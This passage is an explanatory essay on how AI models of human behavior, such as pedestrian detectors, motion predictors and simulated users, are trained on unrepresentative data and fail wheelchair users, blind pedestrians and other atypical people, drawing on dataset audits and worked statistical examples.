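# Whose Behavior AI Models of Humans Are Trained On, and Who Bears the Failures

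## What a model of human behavior is and whom it can miss

A human model is any learned component of an AI system that represents people. It may find them in a camera image, forecast where they will walk, copy what they do or estimate what they want. Engineers usually build one by collecting recordings of people and adjusting the model's parameters until its output matches the recordings. The model therefore tends to work best for people who resemble those recorded. It can fail for an atypical person, meaning someone whose appearance or behavior is rare in the data or differs from it. "Atypical" here describes how a person relates to a dataset and is not a judgment of the person.

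An often-repeated example comes from Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. She has a friend who pushes a wheelchair backward with the feet, fast and on a wavering line. In *We Count*, a talk for a workshop on the web and machine learning during the COVID-19 pandemic, Treviranus recalled using this friend in 2015 to test models that guide automated vehicles through intersections. Every model would have proceeded and run the friend over. The developers told her to come back when the models had been trained on more data about people in wheelchairs at intersections. When she did, the models produced the same decision "with greater confidence". She explained that the added data showed people in wheelchairs moving forward.

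The sequel comes from Treviranus herself. She repeated it in an interview for This is HCD's *The Human Starburst* (2026), a design podcast, and added that some developers had even oversampled the new data, giving those examples more than their natural share of the training. Other details differ between accounts. In the podcast, the test took place in 2013, at the request of "our Ministry of Transportation". *AI som inte diskriminerar* (2019), an article from the Swedish disability organization Funktionsrätt Sverige, gives the year as 2016 and names the friend Alice. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017), Treviranus wrote about a man named Adam who has cerebral palsy and travels the same way. She mentioned no test there, but said she expected machines to understand him no better than strangers do. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*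 (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019), which Treviranus co-wrote, also mentions the friend but gives no test result.

Many readers will know a stronger version, in which the system also failed to recognize the friend as a person. Neither of her spoken accounts includes that detail. It appears in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund (DREDF), a US advocacy group. Moura cites a 2018 essay by Treviranus for it and calls the evidence anecdotal.

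This evidence is anecdotal: none of these accounts names the models, gives the number of trials or reports a confidence score, and Treviranus has published no data from the tests. The story still comes up in policy debates, where DREDF's *A wheelchair user crossed the street* refers to "modeling and anecdotes" of automated vehicles speeding up at wheelchair users. But the story cannot show how often driving systems failed such people when the tests were run, or how often they do now.

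The mechanism she describes is sound, though. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a wheelchair user will move in the direction they face, and every wheelchair user in its data does so. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from n such examples, gives (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is about 92% for ten examples and 99.9% for a thousand. More data of the same kind raises the estimate, which makes it less accurate for someone who travels backward.

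### Five kinds of human model

Moura's version describes an error in detection, failing to recognize a person, while Treviranus's own describes an error in prediction, expecting a wheelchair to roll forward. Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023) similarly divides a driverless car's work into seeing its environment, predicting what is about to happen and deciding what to do.

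A detector takes an image and returns labeled boxes around the objects in it. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) trained seven detectors to sort pedestrians into nine categories, including cane users, people resting with a walker and people pushing an empty wheelchair. Most road datasets put all of these people in a single "pedestrian" category.

A motion predictor takes the recent movement of the people or vehicles in a scene and returns the paths they are likely to follow. Waymo, which develops self-driving technology and operates robotaxis, runs a competition in which entrants train such models on the same data and compare their forecasts. The Max Planck Society, whose researchers have won it twice, gives the example of several vehicles nearing a junction, any of which might turn either way. The predictor often depends on a detector that identifies the objects in the scene. In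 the fatal Uber crash of 2018, according to Hackaday's *Fatalities vs False Positives* (2018), the car's software labeled the pedestrian an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and its predictions of her path varied.

An imitation model copies human actions without first making a forecast. A driving policy of this kind learns from recordings of human drivers to map what they saw to how they used the wheel and pedals. If no recorded driver encountered a wheelchair coming backward off the curb, the policy has no response to copy, so it relies on what a driver did in the most similar recorded scene.

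A reward model scores outcomes by how much people would want them. Chatbot developers show raters pairs of answers, fit a reward model to the raters' choices, and train the chatbot to earn high scores. Inferring what people want from their choices requires an assumption about how people choose. The most common is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people are exponentially more likely to choose better options.

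A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a person while developers train or test an AI agent. In τ-Bench, a test of customer service agents, the simulated user is given a task, such as returning an order, and talks to the agent, which must make the right changes in a shop's database. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated user with real people to find out how well it stands in for them.

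### Training error, test error and distribution shift

Developers set a model's parameters using examples called training data, and the model's error on those examples is its training error. A model can reach a very low training error by memorizing the examples, so developers hold some examples back from training and measure the model's error on those. They usually publish this second figure, called the test error.

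A model's error on held-back test examples predicts how well it will work in use only to the extent that the people it encounters resemble the people in those examples. Liu and colleagues filmed all their data in one Montréal parking lot on one day. Their test set has 5,156 frames, of which 799 come from a video that also supplied 13,248 training frames. A good score on this test set is evidence of how well the model works in that lot and that weather, but much weaker evidence of how well it would work at a crowded crossing in January.

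Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers under this kind of shift in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*. They trained the classifiers on an outside collection of wheelchair pictures and evaluated them on 467 new images of their own. The convolutional networks, a common type of image model, did well on the clean images but worse when the researchers added strong artificial blur to the same images.

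One person who moves differently is enough to cause distribution shift, even if the street and lighting are ones the model otherwise handles well. The published test error will barely reflect this. If such a person accounts for one test example in a thousand, failing on all of those examples adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the model's overall error.

### Three ways of being atypical

Some people behave like everybody else but appear rarely in the data, such as someone on a mobility scooter of unusual build who crosses at the lights. Disability Rights UK quotes a warning from the UK's Law Commission that developers of self-driving vehicles may not have trained their systems on the full variety of wheelchairs and scooters. Ahmed and colleagues note that existing mobility-aid datasets record only that a wheelchair is present, though wheelchairs vary widely in frame, means of propulsion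 and accessories. More examples should help in these cases, because they don't contradict what the model has learned from other pedestrians.

Behavior that conflicts with the majority's is a different problem, and it can affect people who are not rare. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analyzes 8,883 judgments from 135 people who use canes, walkers, wheelchairs or scooters. They looked at street-view images of sidewalk barriers and answered whether they could get past. At least 80% of respondents agreed in only 36 of 260 combinations of image and mobility aid. For surface problems, narrow sidewalks and objects in the way, between 30 and 60% of people shifted their answers in the opposite direction from their group. Some of those reversals may be noise, since each person's profile is based on about 50 answers. But a model given only the label "manual wheelchair" has to make the same prediction for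 people who disagree with one another, and collecting data from more manual wheelchair users will not resolve the disagreement.

Treviranus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference*, argues that even if developers included disabled people in exact proportion to their numbers, the model would still "side with the statistically average." Whether she is right depends on what the model can observe. Suppose one wheelchair user in fifty travels backward, and nothing in the model's input distinguishes that person from the other forty-nine. The best possible prediction, even with unlimited data, is 98% forward and 2% backward. That prediction is accurate for wheelchair users as a group but badly wrong, at every crossing, for the person who travels backward.

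If the input includes feet pushing against the ground, a head turned over the shoulder and two seconds of backward travel, a flexible model can learn a separate prediction for people who move this way, provided it gets enough examples. So her claim holds when the input doesn't show the difference, but it is too strong as a general law of statistical reasoning.

Her friend is atypical in both respects. Footage of people who travel backward is scarce, and the nearest plentiful examples, ordinary wheelchair users, would lead a model to predict the wrong direction. The developers' remedy in the story addressed the scarcity of wheelchairs but not of backward travel. Treviranus later tried a method she calls the "lawnmower of justice," which cuts down the number of similar examples in the middle of the data so that a model has to attend to the edges. According to Funktionsrätt Sverige, training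 then took longer, but the friend would not have been run over. No data is given for this result either, and Treviranus describes the method as very early. If the account is accurate, the models' input must already have contained enough information to distinguish the friend from more typical cases.

### Typical for one model, atypical for another

Whether a person is atypical depends on the dataset, so someone can be ordinary for one human model and an outlier for another. In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) based a research agenda on this, considering which disabilities each class of AI might handle badly. A deaf signer may walk like the people in a motion predictor's training data, while software that reads faces misclassifies the strong expressions of sign language as anger, an example from Trewin and colleagues. Someone with a prosthetic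 leg may have an unremarkable face but a gait that a security system flags.

Dialect, like disability, can cause such mismatches. Seshadri and colleagues had Americans complete shopping tasks with the same AI agent. It succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated users also predicted the second group's results less accurately. A person's dialect doesn't affect how they cross a road, but the cerebral palsy of Adam, in the 2017 article, affects both his speech and his movement. A voice interface and a motion predictor may therefore both fail him, for unrelated reasons.

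### Trained on, served and exposed

Three groups have a stake in a model of human behavior, and they may not overlap. Some people supplied the training data. Others buy or use the system built on it. Others are only exposed to that system, like a pedestrian who encounters a self-driving car at a crossing without having agreed to anything.

The PMMA dataset clearly separates the first group from the last. It is meant to help detectors recognize people with mobility aids, but the people in it are graduate students who don't use them outside the recordings. They acted the parts, swapping wheelchairs, walkers and canes during each session. A student in a borrowed wheelchair gives a detector the right outline, but may not move like someone who has used a wheelchair for twenty years. A motion predictor trained on such footage would reproduce any difference.

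In *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, Binns and Kirkham (2021) distinguish assistive technology for disabled people, such as sign language recognition, from tools that affect disabled people without being designed for them, such as software that determines who is eligible for benefits. The same technology can both serve a person and put them at risk. Nonprofit Quarterly asks whether companies are designing automated vehicles with disabled riders in mind, and separately what dangers the vehicles pose to disabled pedestrians. A blind person may gain a great deal of independence from riding in an automated car, but be in danger when walking near cars of the same make if those cars are poor at detecting guide dogs.

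Customers can complain or take their money elsewhere, but a pedestrian may not know which company's software was driving. This is one reason to adopt Trewin and colleagues' recommendation that "those impacted" as well as users should have a way to raise concerns. The Law Commission also saw a difficulty for regulators, because a self-driving fleet could reduce total injuries while its occupants get the benefit and people outside the car face new risks. It noted that the public is less willing to accept a risk that seems unfairly shared.

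## How people go missing from the data

A pedestrian can encounter a self-driving car without having appeared in the footage its developers used. To be filmed and labeled, a person has to be out on a street that someone films, come close enough to the camera, stay in view and fit a category that annotators can choose. People are missed at each step, usually without anyone deciding to exclude them.

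*Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023) examines who appears in six public datasets that researchers use to train person detectors. Five annotators labeled over 90,000 of the people in them by age, sex, skin tone and means of transport.

| Dataset | Filmed in | Conditions | Adults | Children | Age unclear | Wheelchair users |
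|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (2012) | Karlsruhe area | day, dry | 91.97% | 2.71% | 4.13% | 0 |
| Tsinghua-Daimler (2016) | Beijing | day, dry | 98.09% | 0.32% | 1.40% | 0 |
| CityPersons (2017) | 27 cities, mostly German | day, dry | 90.58% | 2.34% | 5.85% | 0.05% |
| EuroCity Persons (2019) | 31 cities in 12 European countries | day and night, dry and wet | 95.19% | 1.32% | 3.20% | 0.09% |
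| BDD100K (2020) | four US areas | day and night, dry and wet | 95.06% | 0.94% | 3.64% | 0.08% |
| nuImages (2020) | Boston and Singapore | day and night, dry, wet and snow | 96.25% | 0.95% | 2.72% | 0.04% |

Adults make up more than 90% of the people in every dataset, and children about 1% on average. The paper's summary puts wheelchair users at "less than 1%", but its breakdown gives far lower figures. Applying those percentages to the number of people the team planned to label in each dataset gives about 60 wheelchair users in 90,000 people. The number of individuals may be smaller, because the annotation tool for nuImages copied a person's labels from one frame to the rest of the sequence, so one wheelchair user can count several times.

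### Where and when the cameras film

The choice of city strongly affects who appears. Annotators marked dark skin for 12% of the people in BDD100K and 18% in nuImages, both filmed at least partly in the US, but for about 3% or less in the other four datasets. The season matters too. In the Beijing footage, annotators could not tell the skin tone of 48% of people, probably because the cyclists were bundled up against the cold. Half of the datasets contain only dry daytime scenes, so anyone who mostly goes out after dark is missing from them.

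Liu and colleagues point out that a camera on a car has a poor view of pedestrians because it sits low and other vehicles get in the way. They also note that most driving datasets consist of clips lasting a few seconds. A clip that short can show what someone looks like, but if that person needs half a minute to cross the road, it will contain only part of the crossing.

Some people are missing from the data because they can't get to the places where it is recorded. Nobody will film a wheelchair user on a sidewalk that wheelchair users can't get onto, so a dataset could match the people on a street perfectly and still leave out everyone who can't use it. In the survey data that *Passable for Whom?* analyzes, respondents said in 38% of their answers that they could not get past the pictured spot. The images came from a collection of sidewalk barriers, so this is not an estimate for sidewalks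 in general.

### Who is large enough to count

The six datasets contain 507,049 boxes around people. Fernández Llorca and colleagues considered only boxes with an area of at least 6,000 pixels, because annotators struggle to judge attributes in smaller ones. This left 107,856, or about 21%. Developers can still train on the other roughly 400,000 boxes, but the audit doesn't describe the people in them.

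A size filter like this one can exclude children at distances where it keeps adults. A child 1.2 meters tall, with the same proportions as an adult of 1.7 meters, covers only about half as many pixels at the same distance, so the child has to be about 30% closer to the car to pass. If children and adults were spread evenly over the ground in front of the camera, the filter would keep children at about half the rate it keeps adults. The reported 1% could be well below the real share of children in the footage for this reason alone.

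### The labels on offer

Annotators can record only the labels they are given. In their dataset audit, Fernández Llorca and colleagues used "adult", "kid" and "unknown" for age. They left out a separate label for older people because both annotators and detectors find them hard to tell from younger adults. The labels for means of transport were pedestrian, bicycle, wheelchair, personal mobility device (such as an electric scooter) and "unknown". Someone with a white cane, a walker or a guide dog is labelled a pedestrian, so the audit can't be used to count how many such people the datasets contain.

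The instructions also favored the majority. Annotators were to choose "kid" only for people who were clearly distinguishable as children, and a smaller size was "a must", so a tall twelve-year-old would be labeled an adult or unknown. In all six datasets, more people have an unknown age than the label "kid". Most of them may well be adults, but the true share of children could be several times the published figure. The uncertainty is even greater for wheelchair users, because in every dataset that includes any, people with an unknown means of transport outnumber them by at least fifty to one.

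To check the labels, all five annotators labeled the same sample of about 5,400 people. Their raw agreement on age was about 95%. This sounds reassuring, but when nearly everyone is an adult, annotators will usually agree even if they barely look at the images. Fleiss' kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of labels that agree, and Pₑ is the share that would agree if annotators assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. If 95% of labels are "adult", two random labels will both be "adult" about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). The paper reports P = 94.69% and Pₑ = 90.90%, so kappa is 3.79 / 9.10, or about 0.42. This means the annotators achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance. Their raw agreement on whether people were walking in a group was almost the same, at 94.62%, but those labels were much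 more evenly spread, so Pₑ was about 40% and kappa was 0.91.

A few disagreements about a rare class are enough to pull kappa down, so a low kappa doesn't prove that annotators were careless. Most of the disputes over age involved the "unknown" label, and the annotators split purely between adult and child in only 50 cases. But if 1% of the sample were children, there would be about 54 of them, roughly as many as the adult-child disputes. The 95% agreement is therefore very weak evidence that annotators can recognize a child.

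Annotators can agree even less about how much of a person or object is hidden, which dataset makers often record so that others can filter on it. Ahmed and colleagues had two annotators rate the occlusion of wheelchairs in 102 images, and a similar kappa statistic was 0.05, close to chance. If a developer used such labels to remove heavily hidden wheelchairs, the selection would be largely random.

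### Do annotators overlook wheelchair users?

*In the blind spot of AI-based mobility* (Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues, 2026) used webcams to track the gaze of 1,272 people in 26 cities. Each participant saw 14 illustrated dilemmas in which a vehicle's brakes fail, and clicked on one of two outcomes. Seven dilemmas involved a self-driving shuttle and seven a human driver. In each set of seven, one dilemma had wheelchair users as passengers, and the other six varied traits such as age, income and nationality.

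The data are less clear than the study's conclusion that viewers consistently overlook people with reduced mobility. Participants did spend the least time on the wheelchair dilemmas, averaging 6.47 seconds in the self-driving version against 6.68 to 7.70 seconds for the others, but this is the time spent on the whole scene. They spent 5.6% of that time looking at the wheelchair users, compared with 5.3% to 7.2% for the relevant figures in the other categories. The shares for age and micromobility (a cyclist or delivery robot) were slightly lower than for wheelchair users. The study also places 79% of participants in a "Low Disability and Diversity Awareness" group for the self-driving dilemmas, but this group's average score for disability was only 0.056 standard deviations below the overall mean, which is weak evidence of a blind spot.

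Even a clear result would not tell us much about annotators. The participants were members of an online survey panel who decided who would come to harm while a webcam tracked their gaze to within about 1.5 centimeters. Annotators instead go through the marked people one at a time, zoom in where necessary and choose from a menu. Ibrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a short look is also ambiguous, because people may decide quickly about someone they care about. In their laboratory version, with 16 university students and staff, the technical participants paid less attention to disability than the social scientists did in the self-driving dilemmas but more in the human-driver ones. One group had seven people and the other nine, so this could easily be noise.

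A better test would give annotators images of known wheelchair users and count how many they mislabel. The shared sample in the 2023 audit comes closer to this than eye tracking does, and agreement on means of transport was good (kappa = 0.84). But at the rates in the table, that sample would have included only three or four wheelchair users.

### Who gets into a motion-capture collection

Getting into a motion-capture dataset is much harder than walking past a car's camera. For *HHI-Assist* (Saadatnejad, 2025), a dataset of people physically helping one another, participants wore suits with 50 reflective markers and moved in view of 20 infrared cameras. Software then fitted their movements to a 21-joint skeleton of an average human, scaled to each participant's size. To take part in this kind of recording, a person has to reach the lab, get into the suit and have a body that the skeleton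 can represent.

*The Cadaver in the Machine* (2024) reviews 278 papers on body measurement and motion capture. According to the review, many systems still calculate the mass and balance of body parts using formulas derived from a US Air Force study of eight older white men's cadavers. Only 12% of the validation studies in the review compared a system's accuracy across different kinds of people.

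Three collections supply much of the data for general models of 3D movement. AMASS combines 15 marker-based datasets and, according to the survey *Motion Generation* (2025), contains 42 hours of movement from 346 people. HumanML3D adds text descriptions to 14,616 sequences, or about 29 hours. Its sequences come from AMASS and a smaller dataset, according to *Grounded Gesture Generation* (2025), so anyone missing from both is also missing from HumanML3D. Motion-X is larger, with 81,084 sequences and 144 hours, and is also assembled from other datasets.

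*Text to Blind Motion* (Kim, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) found no participants with disabilities and no mobility aids in any of the three datasets. The paper reported that nobody had yet released a 3D motion dataset that included people with disabilities. Its dataset, BlindWays, contains the movements of 11 blind or low-vision pedestrians who wore motion sensors on real streets.

The broader claim no longer holds. *Care-PD* (Adeli, Klabučar and colleagues, 2025) provides 18.66 hours of 3D walking data from 362 people, most of them patients with Parkinson's disease or dementia. The claim may have been too strong even in 2024, because the paper describes only two of its nine source datasets as newly public. The narrower finding about the big collections seems to stand, because the paper still describes AMASS as data from healthy people.

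This omission seems to matter. Training a model on Care-PD reduced its average error in reconstructing the position of patients' joints from 60.8 to 7.5 millimeters. Some of this large improvement may come from the model learning the format of the recordings rather than the patients' gait.

The Care-PD team cut turns and stops out of the hallway recordings from two Toronto care facilities, although an impaired gait may differ most from a typical one at these moments. People with severely impaired walking, who often need assistive devices, are rare among the scored recordings. The team also left body shape data out of the release to protect patients' privacy.

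Researchers can, however, find enough people with unusual gaits to record. *BiomechGPT* (2025) uses 71.1 hours of movement from 750 participants, more of both than AMASS, and many of the participants had gait impairments. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Trustworthy Clinical Gait Analysis* (2026) recorded 41 people at a rehabilitation hospital with only cameras and no markers. Ten used prosthetic legs, and patients with neurological conditions used canes, crutches or walkers in 62 of their 170 trials. The shortage in general collections therefore comes more from where their makers looked for recordings than from a lack of people to record.

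Researchers sometimes use actors instead of people with the relevant experience or condition. Saadatnejad assigned participants the role of care receiver without requiring any experience of receiving care. *The Cadaver in the Machine* describes fall-detection systems whose developers asked healthy people to imitate abnormal walks. *WheelPose* (2024) took more care with artificial data. It generated synthetic images of wheelchair users, then asked 13 participants how easy the movements were and how often they made them. Their answers varied, but for each movement, some participants had seen or knew of a wheelchair user who made it.

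### What the newer datasets add

PMMA, the Montréal dataset in which graduate students acted as mobility-aid users, has over 28,000 images filmed from a four-meter-high pole. Liu and colleagues say they know of no other public dataset that shows wheelchairs, walkers and canes in real outdoor scenes and supports both detection and tracking. But Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier dataset, from 2023, of mobility-aid users filmed by cameras at crossroads.

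PMMA's nine categories show where detectors struggle. Liu and colleagues scored the detectors on average precision, which measures how well they find people, categorize them and place boxes around them. The best detector reached 72.2% for people in self-propelled wheelchairs and 44.1% for pedestrians without an aid, but no detector exceeded 14.0% for cane users. Most of the confusion was between cane users and other pedestrians, probably because a cane is so thin. A car with this problem might still detect a person and brake, but it would miss the cane, which could have helped it predict what that person would do next.

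The number of images makes PMMA look more varied than it is. The students shared three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, and consecutive video frames are nearly identical.

The Wheelchair Configuration Image Dataset, the test set that Ahmed and colleagues released in November 2026, has only 467 photographs, but they come from many different sources. Its labels mark 354 wheelchairs as manual and 113 as powered, and also cover frame type, lighting and viewpoint. All four models in the study recognized powered chairs less reliably than manual ones. The best model identified 95% of the manual chairs and 84% of the powered ones.

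This dataset is mainly meant for vehicles preparing to pick up wheelchair users, rather than for cars trying to avoid them. It also shows how people can be left out even when researchers set out to include them. Ahmed and colleagues rejected 116 candidate images for showing children. They also discarded 75 images from PMMA because their annotators had labeled the chairs as powered, while PMMA described them as self-propelled. Their definition of a manual wheelchair covers chairs moved by hand rims or by an attendant, which excludes the chair of Treviranus's friend, who pushes with the feet.

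### Representative and sufficient are different aims

A representative sample contains each group in the same proportion as the population does. If a group is small, the sample may still not be sufficient, because it may contain too few people from that group to train a model on them or to measure how well the model works for them.

Suppose, for illustration, that one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair. Without street counts from the same places, nobody can say how far the six driving datasets fall short of the real figure. At one in 200, a representative sample of 90,000 people would include 450 wheelchair users, over seven times as many as the audit suggests. If one in fifty of them travels backward, and a tenth of the footage is from after dark, we should expect nine people traveling backward in total and about one at night, quite possibly none.

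Testing has the same problem. Suppose a detector fails to find about 20% of wheelchair users. To measure this miss rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 246 wheelchair users (1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05²). A representative test set would need more than 49,000 people to include that many. With only 60 wheelchair users, the margin of error is about 10 points. Both calculations assume that every example is a different person, so repeated frames of the same person would make the estimates less certain.

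The practical way to get enough examples is to deliberately oversample rare groups. If collectors record how heavily they oversampled each group, they can still weight the results to estimate the error rate for the whole population. They also need variety within each group, because a thousand more examples of wheelchair users rolling forward won't show how wheelchair users move in other ways.

Recruiting enough people from a specific group, such as mobility-aid users, takes work. The survey behind *Passable for Whom?* recruited these users directly, whereas a representative survey would have to contact far more people to reach as many of them. Its organizers removed 5,239 fraudulent sign-ups and 68 suspicious surveys, which left 190 responses.

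## How training turns a small share of the data into a large error

Developers usually train a model by adjusting its parameters to lower its average loss, which is the error averaged over all the training examples. If those examples come from K groups of people, the average loss is a weighted sum:

L = π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + π_K L_K

Here π_k is group k's share of the examples, and L_k is the average error within that group. The 60 or so wheelchair users among 90,000 people in the six driving datasets would have a combined weight of about 0.07%.

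A small group's errors therefore count for as little in training as they do in a test score. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the data, and a detector misses everyone in it and 2% of everyone else. The overall miss rate is 2.98%. Finding half of the people in the small group would lower that rate by 0.5 points, about as much as cutting the miss rate for everyone else from 2% to 1.5%. The two improvements are therefore worth about the same when training minimizes average loss. The second may also be easier, because there are 99 times as many examples to learn from.

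Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this pattern of low overall error and high error in a small group "representation disparity". Averages can also hide large errors in trajectory prediction. *SAIL* (2026) reports that the best of one baseline model's five forecasts was off by 1.28 meters on average, but by 8.86 meters in the worst 1% of cases. Those cases contributed only about 7% of the average. Some gap is guaranteed when cases are selected by their error, so these figures show how bad the worst forecasts were, not that the model failed any particular group.

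### A pedestrian at the curb

The following example is invented. A pedestrian pauses at the curb, and a model has to predict whether they will step out within two seconds. Suppose that 10% of sighted pedestrians and 60% of blind pedestrians do, and that one pedestrian in 100 is blind. If nothing in the input shows who is blind, the model's best prediction is the same for everyone:

0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 60% = 10.5%

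This is almost exactly right for sighted pedestrians and far too low for blind ones. Log loss puts a number on the difference. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what then happened, and its unit is the nat. A prediction of 10.5% costs 1.397 nats per blind pedestrian on average. The correct prediction of 60% would still cost 0.673 nats, because it doesn't reveal which individuals will step out. The mistake itself therefore costs about 0.72 nats:

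0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.105) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.895) ≈ 0.72

Since only 1% of pedestrians are blind, this adds about 0.007 nats to an average loss of 0.336, or roughly 2%. If a car treats any prediction below 50% as "will wait", it is right 89.5% of the time but predicts that every blind pedestrian will wait.

Now suppose every blind pedestrian carries a white cane and the model can detect it. Given enough examples, the model can predict 60% for people with a cane and 10% for everyone else. This removes the whole mistake, but average loss falls only from 0.336 to 0.329, and accuracy rises only from 89.5% to 89.7%. A developer who looked only at those two figures might conclude that the cane hardly matters.

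If a model detects the canes of only some blind pedestrians, its predictions improve for them but get slightly worse for the rest. When it detects the canes of four in five, its prediction for people without a visible cane drops to 10.1%, and the error for the remaining fifth rises from 0.72 to 0.75 nats. This could easily happen in practice, given how badly the detectors tested on PMMA did with cane users.

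### Three causes that need different cures

A model can fail a small group because it has too few examples of them, because its input lacks the cue that sets them apart, or because its objective favors the majority. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) separates similar causes by splitting each group's expected error into variance, noise and bias.

Variance is the error from training on a limited sample. Suppose the model can detect canes, but its training data include only ten people with one. The share of those ten who step out could easily be anywhere from 30% to 90%. With 1,000 cane users, the margin shrinks to about 3 points either way, so the right fix is to collect more examples. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict from census data whether people earned over $50,000, and it missed a larger share of high earners among women than among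 men. This gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that about 4 points of it would remain even with unlimited data.

Noise, in this sense, is the error that even the best possible model would make with the inputs available. If the cane is invisible, more footage of blind pedestrians in their natural proportion only makes the model more confident in the 10.5% figure, much as more footage of forward-moving wheelchairs did in the Treviranus account. Reducing this error requires measuring something new. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can equalize their errors unless it has extra information or predicts less accurately than the inputs allow. In the income data, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs but only 15.7% of the men. They suggest that the available variables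 explain men's salaries better in these jobs, and that finer job categories might help.

Bias is the error that remains, however much data the model gets, because the chosen type of model can't fit a group's pattern. The training objective determines which group bears that error. Suppose the model's input includes the cane and the data has plenty of examples, but the model is too simple to use every cue. Using the cane would lower average loss by 0.007 nats. If using sighted pedestrians' head direction instead would lower it by 0.02, training will favor head direction. A more flexible model might use both cues, and a different objective could give the cane priority. Another option is to train a separate model for each group, but when Chen and colleagues tried this, both groups' error rates rose because each model had less data.

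Developers can tell these causes apart by training on samples of increasing size and plotting each group's error. If a small group's error is still falling steeply, more examples should help. If it has leveled off far above the other groups' error, the problem is more likely the input or the model. Overall results won't show either pattern. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers typically use aggregate test sets to measure how language models improve with data and size.

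Even when a group is scarce, adding more of its data may not help. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of fixed size while varying one subgroup's share from 0 to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it was fine-tuned without any of them. Neither a group's scarcity in the original training data nor poor initial accuracy reliably predicted whether more data would help. The difference between the pre-trained model's internal representations of the two groups was a better predictor. The experiments covered medical images, colored digits and online comments, so the results may not hold for pedestrians.

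### When developers discard unusual people as noise

Developers often remove examples that look like mistakes, and high loss is a common sign of one. But people whom the model predicts badly also produce high loss. In the curb example, a prediction of 10.5% makes everyone who steps out look surprising. A cleaning rule that deleted some of these examples at random would remove blind pedestrians at six times the rate of sighted ones. In the remaining data, blind people would appear to wait more often than they do.

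*Conformal-in-the-Loop for Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data* (2024) found a similar problem with a training method that drops the examples it is most uncertain about. On the Cityscapes street dataset, the best setting removed about 1% of the data. Removing too much hurt performance because the uncertain examples usually came from rare classes of things in the image, rather than rare groups of people.

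Privacy protection can have the same effect. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a filter on handwritten digits, some in a color unusual for their class. The filter removed more of the unusually colored digits, and the model got worse at recognizing them. Without the filter, a measure of how much a model leaks about a single training example was 1.145 for an unusually colored digit and 0.043 for one in the usual color. Models are more likely to memorize rare examples, so any method that limits memorization tends to affect those examples most.

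Developers can't just keep every high-loss example, because some are errors. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could create high-loss data that resembles a minority group, and they leave open whether an algorithm can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. A person who checks high-loss examples before deleting them can at least keep the obviously valid ones, such as a correctly labeled example of a wheelchair user moving backward.

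### When badly served users leave

If developers retrain a product on data from its users, a small group's share can shrink because the product serves it badly. Hashimoto and colleagues model this as follows:

λ_k(t+1) = λ_k(t) · ν(R_k) + b_k

λ_k(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t, R_k is the group's average loss, ν is the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and b_k is the number of new arrivals. After each round, the developers retrain the model on whoever remains.

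Repeatedly retraining a model on the users who stay can make a fair model unfair. Suppose one group wants the model to output −1, an equally large group wants +1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the output and what they want. An output of 0 minimizes average loss and serves both groups equally. If chance makes one group slightly larger, retraining moves the output toward that group. More of its members then stay, while more of the others leave. With a retention rate of e^(−loss), a small imbalance grows by about 10% per round. In a classification example that started with 1,000 users in each of two groups, one group had almost vanished after 500 rounds.

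To test the idea with people, the team built text autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, varying the share in African American English. They assigned 1,000 online workers to retype tweets from one of the two dialect groups and asked whether they would keep using the system. Among workers given African American English tweets, retention was 0.7 with ordinary training and 0.85 with a method that put more weight on high-loss examples. The workers stood in for speakers of the dialect, and the researchers simulated the later rounds from survey answers, so the study didn't observe any group leaving a real product.

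*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) reports a similar result in a simulation with 495 users in one group and 505 in the other. The first group had a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation and the second a 50% chance. Users who received no recommendations left, and the second group came to dominate.

Developers may not notice such a loop, because the people the model fails drop out of its data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of non-native speakers who give up on a speech recognizer, which then gets data only from native speakers. Average loss can even fall. If blind pedestrians shrank from 1% to 0.1% of the data in the curb example, average loss would drop from 0.336 to 0.326 nats, while their loss would rise from 1.397 to 1.421.

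The model fits pedestrians less well because they aren't customers. Those who feel unsafe around automated cars may also avoid the streets where the cars operate, which would reduce their share of the data.

### Giving a small group more weight

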